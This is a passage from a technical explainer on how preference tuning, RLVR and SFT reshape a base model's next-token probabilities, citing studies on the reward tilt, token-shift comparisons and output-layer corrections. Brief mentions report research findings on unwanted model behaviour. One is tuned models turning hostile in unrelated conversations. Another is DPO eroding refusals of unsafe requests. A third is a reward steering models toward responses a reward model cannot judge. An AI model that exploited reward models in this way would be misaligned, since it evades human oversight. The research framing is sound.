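The tilt becomes a temperature if the reward rises with the reference model's own log-probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters create such a reward because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

r = r(true) + α log p(y|x),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the tilt gives

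q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^γ × exp(r(true)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The last factor is constant among responses of equal true merit, so the tuned model raises their reference probabilities to the power γ. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1/γ to whole responses rather than single tokens.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

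On four further preference datasets, five smaller base models assigned the preferred response a higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence that raters prefer typical text, because these comparisons did not control for correctness and better answers may also be more likely. Even in the matched pairs, two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so raters may have been rewarding clear writing rather than typical writing.

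The size of the effect depends on a detail of the measurement. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula as written gives γ = 6.7, a temperature of 0.15. If raters respond to the average per token, then for responses of n tokens the exponent is

γ = 1 + α/(βn).

That gives a temperature of 0.47 for 5-token answers and 0.95 for 100-token answers, and 0.95 is hardly any sharpening. The exponent would vary with response length, so no single temperature would describe the tilt.

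A chat model in their study told the same joke all five times it was asked for one about cars. Suppose the base model gives one joke a probability of 10% and each of ninety others 1%. Raising these probabilities to the power 6.7 and renormalising makes the favourite practically certain. If the jokes are 20 tokens long, the per-token version has an exponent of 1.29 and raises the favourite only to 18%, so getting it five times in a row would be extremely unlikely. Typicality bias of the measured size could contribute to such a collapse, but on these assumptions there must also be another cause, such as a much weaker KL penalty or a narrow set of SFT examples.

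Some of the lost variety can also be recovered. When Zhang and colleagues asked chat models for several responses with a probability for each, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with ordinary requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. They attribute this to the same sharpening, which favors the most typical reply to any request. If the request is for one joke, that reply is the most typical joke, but if it is for a distribution of jokes, the reply contains several.

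Tuning does not always make outputs too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, depending on the model and dataset, models can also be more varied than the human text they should match, and that SFT can bring their variety closer to that of the human text whether it starts too high or too low. A temperature below 1 is therefore a poor summary of post-training as a whole, even where it describes the effect of raters' tastes.

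### Why a token's weight depends on what follows

To write text that follows the tilt, a model needs a weight for each candidate token. Let s be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and W(s) the average of exp(r/β) over all the complete responses that the reference model would write after s. Adding up the tilted probabilities of every response that begins with s and v gives

q(v|s) = p(v|s) × W(s,v) / W(s).

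The weight on a token is thus the expected exponentiated reward when the reference model writes the rest of the response. The multipliers that corrected a model's confidence in the answer "Canberra" were a special case in which a finished response could have only two possible weights.

Suppose a reply can open with "First" or "Well", each with probability 0.5. After "First" the reference model reaches a good ending 90% of the time, and after "Well" 10% of the time. A good ending has ten times the weight of a bad one. The token weights are

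0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for "First", and
0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for "Well".

The probability of "First" therefore rises to 9.1/11, or about 0.83, although nothing is good about the word itself.

No token calibrator can do this in general, whether it uses temperature, a bias for each token, matrix scaling or any nonlinear map of the logits. A second question could have the same first-token logits but the opposite chances, so that "Well" leads to good endings. "First" should then rise to 0.83 on the original question and fall to 0.17 on the second, but a function of the current logits alone must return the same output for both.

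The exception is when the token is the last in the response, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. No later tokens need to be considered, so the tilt just adds r/β to each option's logit. Multiple-choice tests therefore provide little evidence of how much look-ahead preference tuning involves.

Ignoring the look-ahead makes good endings less likely. If one left the probabilities of the opening word unchanged and applied the 10-to-1 weights only where the ending turns good or bad, good endings would become 99% likely after "First" and 53% likely after "Well". That is 76% overall, compared with 91% under the true tilt.

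The weights also favour openings with uncertain outcomes. Let β be 1, and suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, but their average exponentiated rewards are 2.7 and 4.2, so the uncertain opening gets more weight. The extra weight is reasonable because the tilted model will then produce the better ending 88% of the time. Hahami and colleagues obtain the same expression, β log E[exp(r/β)], when a reward model's estimate of a response's quality is uncertain. They propose a pessimistic version with the signs reversed, because favouring uncertainty in this setting steers a model towards responses that the reward model cannot judge.

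Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, analyze how long it takes to convert between token scores and weights on whole responses. A token's ideal score is its immediate reward plus a "soft value", which summarizes everything that could follow. Converting token scores to whole-response weights takes time proportional to the length of the text, while the reverse takes time that grows exponentially with the length. With Llama-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token replies.

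Training avoids computing this sum. Blondel and colleagues prove that if a network learns ordinary next-token prediction on samples from the tilted distribution, the loss is lowest when its token probabilities already include the look-ahead. Such samples could come from filtering. Fan describes a smoother variant that trains on the reference model's own responses and weights each one in proportion to exp(r/β).

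A real network will only approximate the ideal scores. Blondel and colleagues show that if no score is off by more than ε, the KL divergence from the tilt is at most 2Tε for responses of up to T tokens. This bound is loose for long responses. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, it allows a divergence of 10, far more than the carpet example's divergence of 0.68 from its reference. They checked their results on artificial languages small enough to list every possible response.

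They also observe that the network has to both score the next token and estimate the value of all its possible futures, using only the text so far. The difficulty of that estimate must depend on the reward. The first few words usually make it clear whether a reply will be polite, but they are a much weaker guide to whether a long proof will be correct. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, models predicted their own answers poorly when they reached those answers by written reasoning. For rewards of that sort, a small function on the outputs cannot compute the target, even though the formula for it is short.

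### Where real training departs from the tilt

The reference model in the formula is usually not the base model. Rafailov and colleagues start from an SFT model, and if none is available they first make one by training on the preferred responses. Relative to the base model, even a perfect run of preference tuning therefore gives

q = base × [SFT / base] × exp(r/β) / Z.

The bracket contains everything that SFT changed, and no reward formula limits it. If SFT raises the share of responses that answer a question from 5% to 95%, the tilt only reweights the responses of the resulting model. Later stages are easier to combine because the exponents of the DPO and RLVR tilts add if RLVR takes the DPO model as its reference and each stage reaches its optimum.

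Training also doesn't produce the ideal tilt exactly. Dandapanthula and colleagues call the tilt a simplifying assumption about what post-training produces, and Fan notes that common reinforcement-learning algorithms optimize substitutes for the exact objective. DPO has another problem when each pair has only one judgement. If many people compared the clear and vague answers and 88% chose the clear one, the loss would be lowest at a reward difference of 2. With a single vote for the clear answer, the loss is 0.13 at a difference of 2 and 0.02 at a difference of 4, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. Unless training on similar pairs reduces the difference, the strength of the tilt then depends on when training ends as well as on β.

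One could test how close a tuned model is to its target by sampling many responses to one prompt and plotting the log ratio of tuned to reference probabilities against the reward. If the model matches the target exactly, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β.

The derivation also assumes that the network can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. But all prompts share the same parameters, and developers train on a limited set of prompts. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how the network generalizes, which the objective does not determine. For example, the models that learned to write insecure code then expressed hostility in unrelated conversations.

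### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Generalization also takes place between responses to the same prompt, and this can lead DPO to make even the chosen response less likely. The loss depends only on how much the chosen response has gained relative to the rejected one, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response falls further. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both drop sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

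A drop in probability does not by itself contradict the tilt. The ideal solution lowers the probability of every response whose weight is below the average weight Z, which can include both responses in a pair. Whether a drop contradicts the tilt depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this in a very simple setting in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token, first with SFT and then with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

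| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" harmlessly moved probability to variants of "yes". But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, training often moved probability to tokens with the opposite meaning.

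The output layer helps explain this. It stores a vector for every token, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The words' shared negative meaning largely cancels in the subtraction.

In a toy example, let the vectors be (1, 1) for "No", (1.5, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (−0.5, 1). Moving the state by twice this difference adds 1 to the logit of "No", subtracts 1.5 from that of "Never" and adds 3 to that of "Yes". If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. "No" is now about 100 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen. But "Yes" is the only one whose probability rises, although it was not part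 of any comparison.

Longer responses show the same effect. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the problem to pairs whose internal representations are too similar. If H⁺ is the sum of the network's internal states over the preferred response, and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one, their score is

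H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺,

and pairs with a high score do the most damage. Leaving those pairs out prevented the loss of refusals, and did so more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

The damaged model is still an exact tilt for its own implicit reward, β log(q/p), but that reward is higher for some harmful answers than the data justifies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model rarely produces.

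*ECHO* (2026) studies models that preference optimization has driven to repeat a few tokens regardless of context. It attributes the collapse to an offset that the logits share across positions, which acts as a fixed bias on each token, the kind of change that a basic post-hoc calibrator makes. Subtracting half of this offset during generation stopped the collapse. Suppressing only the most inflated token did not help, because the model then repeated the next most inflated one, a rare Cyrillic token. With the offset removed, the model continued text normally but still did not produce the answer format it was meant to learn.

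## Comparing base and chat models token by token

To find out which tokens tuning has changed, one can run a base model and its chat version on the same text and compare their choices at every position. Lin and colleagues did this with three pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and several later papers have copied their method. It has four steps:

1. Give the chat model a prompt and let it write a complete response, always taking its most likely token.
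2. At each position, give the base model the same prompt and everything the chat model has written so far.
3. Sort the base model's vocabulary by probability and look up the chat model's next token. Its place in the list is its base rank.
4. Count the position as unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is higher.

Suppose the chat model begins a reply with "Thank you", and the base model ranks "Thank" 40th after the same question. The first position is then shifted. The text always continues with the chat model's token, so at the second position the base model is given the question followed by "Thank". It almost certainly ranks "you" first, so this position is unshifted.

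The test used 1,000 prompts, 800 of them ordinary requests and 200 attempts to provoke harmful answers. In replies from Llama-2-7B's chat version, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first in the base model's predictions and 92.2% ranked in the top three. The other two chat models, Vicuna (built on Llama-2-7B) and Mistral-7B Instruct, were trained with SFT alone. Lin and colleagues put the share of shifted tokens at 5% to 7% for the three base-chat pairs, slightly below the 7.8% of Llama-2 chat tokens that fell outside the top three. On this measure, the RLHF model doesn't stand out from the two trained with SFT alone.

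Most of the shifted tokens concern style or safety. Common ones include "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot", "sorry" and "Rem", the first fragment of the "Remember" that often opens a closing reminder. Facts mostly fall at unshifted positions. In one example, where the answer is the Chihuahua, the base model ranked the breed's name first, along with most of the details about its weight and length. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the answer by itself.

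The two models' predictions also become more similar as the response goes on. The average KL divergence between them falls, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rises, in places to nearly 1. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the chat model's token in the base model's predictions drops below 5. Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, then designed a prompt that makes base models behave like chat models.

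### What a changed top token rules out

If chat tuning only applied a single temperature to the base model's outputs, every token in the chat model's replies would be the base model's top-ranked token at that position. For Llama-2, 22.3% of tokens are not, which rules out both a single temperature and Xie and colleagues' calibrator, which uses a separate temperature for each token.

In a typical reply from the Llama-2 chat model, the base model would have ranked a different token first at least 55 times, since the replies averaged 247 words and each word is at least one token.

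The other 77.7% of positions count as unshifted, but this is weak evidence that tuning left their distributions unchanged, because the base rank doesn't reflect how probable the tokens are. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 40% and the chat model gives the same token 99%, the position counts as unshifted even though tuning has changed the distribution a great deal. On multiple-choice tests, where tuning seems to change confidence more than answers, a comparison of top tokens would miss most of the effect.

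A change in the top token can also reflect either a large shift in probability or a trivial one. If the base model gives two tokens 41% and 40%, multiplying the second probability by 1.03 is enough to reverse their order. If it gives them 98% and 1%, the second must be multiplied by more than 98. Both positions would count as marginal.

Hewitt and colleagues object that 22.3% of tokens is not negligible, and that even a much smaller share would not show that it is easy to tell which tokens to change. They compare a weak chess engine with a strong one. The two might choose the same move 95% of the time, but working out which of the weak engine's moves to replace, and with what, could be very complicated. In a 40-move game, they would differ on only two moves, but those two could decide the game.

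High agreement is also less remarkable than it sounds, because much of any text is easy to predict. After "Rem" comes "ember", and after "as well" usually comes "as". *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models whose abilities clearly differ. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 solved problems in mathematics and science, and a 1.5-billion-parameter base model predicted each token of its solutions. Except near the start, the small model's top token matched the large model's choice at roughly 70% to 80% of positions. This is about the agreement between Llama-2 and its chat version, even though the small model is not nearly as good at mathematics as the large one.

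### The base model reads the chat model's words

At every position after the first, the base model is continuing a text that a chat model began, so it looks more like a chat model than it does when it writes the whole text itself.

Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and the base model gives the first a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%. Then 99 of the 100 positions count as unshifted. On its own, however, the base model starts differently 99% of the time and may never answer. The probability that it writes this exact reply is 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about 0.4%. If the first token were supplied, the probability would be about 37%.

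Whether to call this a bias depends on what one wants to measure. The KL divergence between two models' whole responses is a sum over positions:

KL(q‖p) = Σ (average KL divergence between the next-token distributions at position t),

where the average runs over openings that q, the chat model, has written. So the chat model's own text is the right place to measure how far tuning has moved it, although one should sample that text and not always take the top token. It is the wrong place to learn what a base model would do unaided, since most of the base model's own text never appears there.

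The shrinking gap fits the idea that tuning mainly changes how common different kinds of text are. Take the prior correction that raised the share of answers from 5% to 95% by multiplying their weight by 361. Let g be the base model's probability that the text so far will turn out to be an answer, and g′ the same probability after one more token. The weight on that token is then

(1 + 360g′) / (1 + 360g).

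At the start, g is 0.05. An opening word that raises it to 0.9 gets a weight of about 17. Once the text has made an answer 99% certain, a token that makes it fully certain gets a weight of only 1.01. A prior correction with a single constant would therefore make large changes to the first few tokens and almost none after that.

Late stylistic tokens, such as the "Rem" that begins a closing reminder, fit less well. By then the text is clearly an answer, so the multiplier for answers can no longer affect which token is chosen. One would have to add a multiplier for a narrower kind of text, answers that end with a reminder.

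Disagreement doesn't always keep falling. Li and colleagues found that when a small base model or a small instruction-tuned model was given the large reasoning model's solutions, its rate of disagreement with the large model fell steeply to about 20%, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base declined steadily, as before. A third small model of the same size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, disagreed with the large model much less from the beginning, so the difference in size is not the main reason for the rebound.

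Most of these disagreements occur at the start of sentences. In the comparisons with reasoning models, the rate of disagreement dropped from about 40% at the first token of a sentence to 15% within a few tokens, then kept falling until the next sentence. The words involved include "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". In effect, each new sentence is a new choice between continuing, checking the work and trying something else, and the preceding text does not determine that choice. A long prefix therefore can't make a base model reason in this way, although it can make one sound like an assistant.

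### Disagreement where the base model is unsure

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their chat versions on school mathematics, MMLU questions and open-ended requests, using 200 prompts of each type. The base model's probability for its own top token was a good guide to where the two models would disagree. When Llama-2-70B gave its top token less than 10% on the mathematics problems, the chat model chose a different token more than 90% of the time.

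Only 11% of positions fall below a threshold of 50%, but they include over 80% of the shifted positions, where tuning made a clear difference. If 5% of all positions are shifted, then of the 11 in every 100 that fall below the threshold, at least 4 are shifted and the rest are false alarms.

This pattern is partly arithmetic. If the base model gives its top token 90%, the others share 10%, and any one of them needs a relative weight of at least 9 to overtake it. If the top token has less than 10%, at least ten others share the rest, and a relative weight barely above 1 may be enough. With almost any moderate change to the logits, even random noise, most disagreements would occur where the base model is unsure. The pattern suggests that few weights are extreme, but it is only weak evidence about what they depend on.

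Fei and colleagues connect their result to the good calibration of base models, and the connection is closer than they spell out. If a base model were calibrated on the chat model's text, then when it gave its top token less than 10% probability, that token would be the chat model's choice less than 10% of the time. The two models would therefore disagree in over 90% of these cases, which matches the measured rate. So at least in this range, a base model's low confidence about the next word seems roughly accurate when it is given the start of a chat reply.

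They also asked whether a small chat model would make the same choices as a large one at the shifted positions. The large chat model's token was among the small one's top three at 65% to 83% of these positions for Llama-2, depending on the task, and at 58% to 88% for Gemma-2. In these two families, choosing the new token usually doesn't require a large model's knowledge, so a small model can supply it during generation. In the OLMo family, whose models are smaller and weaker, the figure was only 38% to 47%.

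### What changes when the reward is a right answer

RLVR is a separate case because it rewards correct answers whether or not people like how the answers are written. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examined two models that had gone straight from pre-training to RLVR. Neither is a chat model in the usual sense. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B and were trained to solve mathematics problems, each with a different training algorithm.

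The more conservative model, SimpleRL, was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The other algorithm, DAPO, modifies GRPO so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and drops the KL penalty.

Meng and colleagues generated 32 solutions to every AIME 2024 problem with each tuned model, then computed the base and tuned models' next-token distributions at each position in this text. They compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the base rank. This divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their mean. It is zero when the distributions agree and at most log 2, or about 0.69. Unlike the base rank, it reflects changes in probability that don't change the top token.

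The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The calculation favours values near zero because the researchers first cut each distribution down to the top tokens that together hold 70% of the probability, to match how the models sampled their solutions. If the base model gives a token 75% and the tuned model gives it 99%, both cut-down distributions contain only that token and the divergence is exactly zero, whereas the full distributions would give about 0.08. But when the researchers repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, the great majority of positions still showed almost no change.

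The sparsity also appeared in Qwen3-8B, which had nearly twice as many training steps as another model in the study, and in a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, so short training alone does not explain it. As with chat models, the average differences were largest near the beginning of the response, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

These percentages are not comparable with the 77.7% for Llama-2 because they are based on a different measure and on mathematical text. Many of the unchanged tokens in that text are digits, operators and other parts of formulas, where there is little choice of token.

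### Reordering the base model's candidates

Meng and colleagues found that the base and tuned models had the same top token at about 30% of the positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1. Comparing only top tokens would have counted these positions as unshifted, although the probabilities had clearly changed.

At the divergent positions, over 80% of DAPO's top tokens and over 90% of SimpleRL's were among the base model's top three. These figures slightly overstate how close the new top tokens are to the base model's, because they include the 30% that did not change. Among the top tokens that did change, roughly 70% for DAPO and 85% for SimpleRL had ranked second or third in the base model. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at divergent positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

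This is partly because RLVR learns from solutions that the model itself has written, so a token can gain probability only if the model sometimes produces it. A token with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in every thousand samples at the same position, and even then it gains only if the solution scores well. The few unlikely tokens that do gain probability may still matter, since they were more common under DAPO, which also produced the better model.

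The divergence at a given word varies with context, which is evidence against the idea that fixed weights per token produce these changes. "The" was among the most frequent words at positions with high divergence, but the divergence was low at the overwhelming majority of its occurrences.

Smaller divergence where the base model is more confident is weaker evidence than it appears, since a fixed weight on a word can have the same effect. Suppose tuning multiplied the odds of "the" by 10 everywhere. Where the base model gave "the" 99%, tuning would raise it to 99.9%, a divergence of about 0.002. Where the base model gave "the" 10% and one other word 90%, tuning would raise "the" to 53%, a divergence of about 0.11. A stricter test would check whether tuning changes the odds between two words, such as "the" and "a", by the same factor in every context.

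The results on uncertainty are stronger evidence that the weights depend on context. DAPO changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about. If the base model gives its first choice 95%, another word needs a relative weight of at least 19 to overtake it. If the weights were fixed, that word would have the same advantage over the first choice everywhere, even where the base model found the two about equally likely. DAPO also left some of the base model's uncertain predictions almost unchanged. A single temperature would have sharpened or flattened all of those, and fixed weights would have left them unchanged only if the competing words happened to have similar weights.

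The base model's uncertainty is not always a reliable guide to where training changes its outputs. SimpleRL's changes, like those from chat tuning, are mostly where the base model was unsure, but a confidence threshold would miss a good part of DAPO's changes because the base model was already confident there.

### Swapping a few tokens

Meng and colleagues tested whether the improvement comes from the small number of changed tokens or from many slight adjustments elsewhere. They had a base model and a tuned model write one solution together. The base model writes by default, and the tuned model supplies the next token wherever the divergence between the two models exceeds a threshold (0.03 in one experiment). In the reverse experiment, the tuned model writes by default and the base model supplies the tokens at the divergent positions.

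The table shows how many tokens the second model had to supply for the first to match, or nearly match, the second's accuracy. The counts exclude tokens the first model would have written anyway.

| Test and tuned model | Tokens taken from | Share of tokens | Average number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | tuned model | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% → over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base model | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
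| AIME 2024, DAPO | tuned model | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | base model | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | tuned model | 1.5% | 13 | 5.3% → over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base model | 4.7% | 31 | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | tuned model | 6.5% | 230 | 5% → over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base model | 9.9% | 181 | 32% → under 4.5% |

Swapping 38 tokens in a solution of about 1,000 tripled the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, and swapping 29 tokens in the other direction removed the gain. The small differences at other positions seem to contribute little.

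Some of this success follows from the design. With a threshold of zero, the tuned model would supply every token on which the two differ at all, so the joint solutions would be the tuned model's. Meng and colleagues prove that, when the threshold is on the KL divergence, the joint distribution differs from the tuned model's by at most the threshold times the average number of positions without a swap. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such positions, the bound is 27, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. The experiment was therefore a real test, though its outcome is not surprising when the models are almost identical at most positions.

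A more telling test limited the number of swaps, so that after a fixed number of tokens from the tuned model, the base model had to finish the solution alone. The first few tokens measurably raised its accuracy, and each further batch raised it more, with no sudden jump. The base model can evidently finish some solutions that it would rarely start on its own.

In the reverse experiment, the base model's substitutes were mostly plausible and often meant about the same as the words they replaced, but they still led to wrong solutions. This fits the reward tilt, in which a token's weight depends on what tends to follow it.

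Switching between models may itself lower accuracy. On AIME 2025, the tuned models with tokens substituted from the base model scored slightly below the base model alone. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference could be noise, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole loss to the missing tuned tokens.

The swaps don't show that the correction is simple, for the same reason as in Hewitt and colleagues' chess comparison. The program has to run the tuned model at every position to find where the two models differ, and it also takes the new token from the tuned model. Replacing 5% of a weak engine's moves with a strong engine's could make it play like the strong one, but only if the strong engine analyzes every position in the game. The swaps also don't settle whether RLVR gives a model new abilities.

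### The same measure for SFT and reinforcement learning

SFT changes more of the distribution than RLVR does. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and compared it with the DAPO model. The SFT model diverged from the base at many more positions, throughout the response, and more often produced tokens that had low probability under the base model.

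The source of the training text may matter as much as the method. The SFT model was trained to imitate a different model's wording, including its habits of phrasing, whereas DAPO reinforced solutions in the base model's own words. SFT on a model's own correct solutions might change its outputs much less.

In *The Imitation Game* (September 2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues returned to the base-rank method. They generated everyday word problems from programming-contest tasks, trained models on them with either SFT or GRPO, and compared the trained models with the starting models.

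| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The SFT figures are very close to those for Llama-2 and its chat version, but the SFT runs did not start from base models. They started from versions of Qwen3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, all of which could already follow instructions. About a fifth of the top tokens still changed, so a change of this size is not specific to chat tuning.

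The gap between SFT and GRPO also reflects more than their different objectives. The SFT runs used a learning rate five times as high as GRPO's, and half of their examples came from a separate collection of mathematics solutions. GRPO had a small KL penalty that kept it near the starting model.

SFT shifted words such as "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", which Zhang and colleagues read as the style and vocabulary of the training problems. GRPO shifted words such as "count", "sum", "total" and "operation", which they read as changes to the calculation itself. Lists of frequent words are weak evidence for that distinction. "Sum" could top the list just because it is common in solutions to such problems, much as "the" topped the list of divergent tokens in the study of RLVR.

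Zhang and colleagues tested three models on general reasoning and on mathematics, and GRPO gave a higher average accuracy than SFT in five of the six comparisons. On mathematics, SFT raised Qwen3-4B's average from 64.2% to 65.0%, while GRPO raised it to 69.0%. GRPO changed far fewer tokens than SFT but usually improved accuracy more, so the share of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has gained from training.

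## Rebuilding chat behaviour with output-side corrections

The share of shifted tokens doesn't measure how hard it is to work out which tokens to shift. A more direct test is to leave a base model's network unchanged, correct its output probabilities with some rule, and see how well the result works as a chat model. The rules researchers have tried range from a page of code to two extra neural networks.

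### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues wrote the simplest correction by hand for Llama-2-7B. At every position, a short program gives each token a score and adds it to the base model's logit. Three rules set the scores:

- Ending: the token that ends the response gets 0.06 for every token written so far.
- Fixed weights: 15 tokens get the same score at every position. For example, "should" gets −6, "I" gets −5 and the left angle bracket gets −4, while the exclamation mark, the line break and several symbols for lists and headings get +1.
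- Repetition: every token that has already appeared gets −1.5.

After 100 tokens, the ending rule multiplies the weight of the end token by about 400. If the base model gives that token a 1% probability at the end of a sentence, the rule raises it to 80%. In the middle of a sentence, where the base model might give it a one-in-a-million probability, the rule raises it only to 0.04%. The program therefore relies on the base model to determine where an answer should stop.

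The negative fixed weights suppress the base model's tendency to copy the brackets and bars of the chat template, and its refusals of harmless requests, which use "I", "We" or "should". The repetition rule divides the weight of a token that has already been used by about 4.5. In the published code, the rule also applies to the words of the user's instruction, which should make the base model less likely to repeat the question.

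As in the response-tuning experiment, the comparison model was the same base model fine-tuned on the LIMA pairs. This model is weaker than Meta's own chat version.

| Rules applied | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except ending | 10.4% |
| All except repetition | 14.3% |
| All except fixed weights | 16.3% |

Removing the rules one at a time lowers the score by 14, 10 and 8 points. These losses add up to 32 points, but the three rules together gain only 22, so the rules must work better together.

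Only the fixed weights are a post-hoc calibrator in the strict sense, a function of the current logits alone. They are equivalent to vector scaling with all the scales set to 1. The ending rule also depends on the length of the response, and the repetition rule depends on which tokens have already appeared. The fixed weights add 8 points on top of the other two rules, and the paper gives no result for them alone.

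The corrected model is still far from parity (50%). Hewitt and colleagues print three of its replies, not selected for quality, and judge that only one, an explanation of kickball, answers the question well. When asked how US states got their names, the model instead describes the size of the country and its first European settlers. The rules are short, but the researchers used feedback from a separate set of 56 instructions to adjust the scores by hand.

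### Retraining only the output layer

A model's output layer multiplies the network's internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, by a matrix W to get the logits. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues keep everything before that step fixed and add a trainable matrix ΔW to W. They train ΔW to imitate the chat model by minimizing the KL divergence from the chat model's next-token distribution to the corrected base model's.

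This turns out to be matrix scaling. Let z = Wh be the old logits. If W has full column rank, which means that any change in h changes at least one logit, one can recover the state from the logits:

h = W⁺z, where W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

The new logits are then

(W + ΔW)h = (I + ΔW W⁺) z,

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket is a fixed matrix, so each new logit is a weighted sum of the old ones. For example, if the state has two numbers, a and b, and the three logits are a, b and a + b, changing the last logit to a + 3b is the same as setting it to the first old logit plus three times the second.

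Conversely, applying any matrix M to the logits Wh gives MWh, the same logits an output layer MW would produce. Retraining the output layer can therefore reproduce any bias-free matrix scaling. It needs only 131 million parameters instead of the billion in M, because the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions.

A calibration matrix at the end of the network can adapt its corrections to the context, because even the logits of tokens with no realistic chance of being chosen carry information about that context. For example, it can make "Therefore" more likely after a calculation but not after a greeting, whereas a fixed weight would make it more likely in both places. The matrix can only use information that the base network represents in its final state.

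Chen and colleagues trained ΔW on about 3,000 questions from four datasets and tested it on other questions from the same four. The table gives the results for two sizes of Llama-2. The last row shows how many replies received the highest harmfulness rating.

| Test | 7B base | 7B corrected | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B corrected | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
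| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful replies | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The corrected model matches the chat model on the two safety tests. Across the two model sizes, it recovers 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA.

A perfect safety score is easier to get than it looks, because the harmfulness test contains only harmful requests and a model that refused everything would also score a perfect zero. The mathematics grader takes the last number in the output as the answer, so the mathematics scores partly measure format. A base model that solves the problem and then starts another usually gets no credit, and any correction that makes it stop after the first answer will raise its score.

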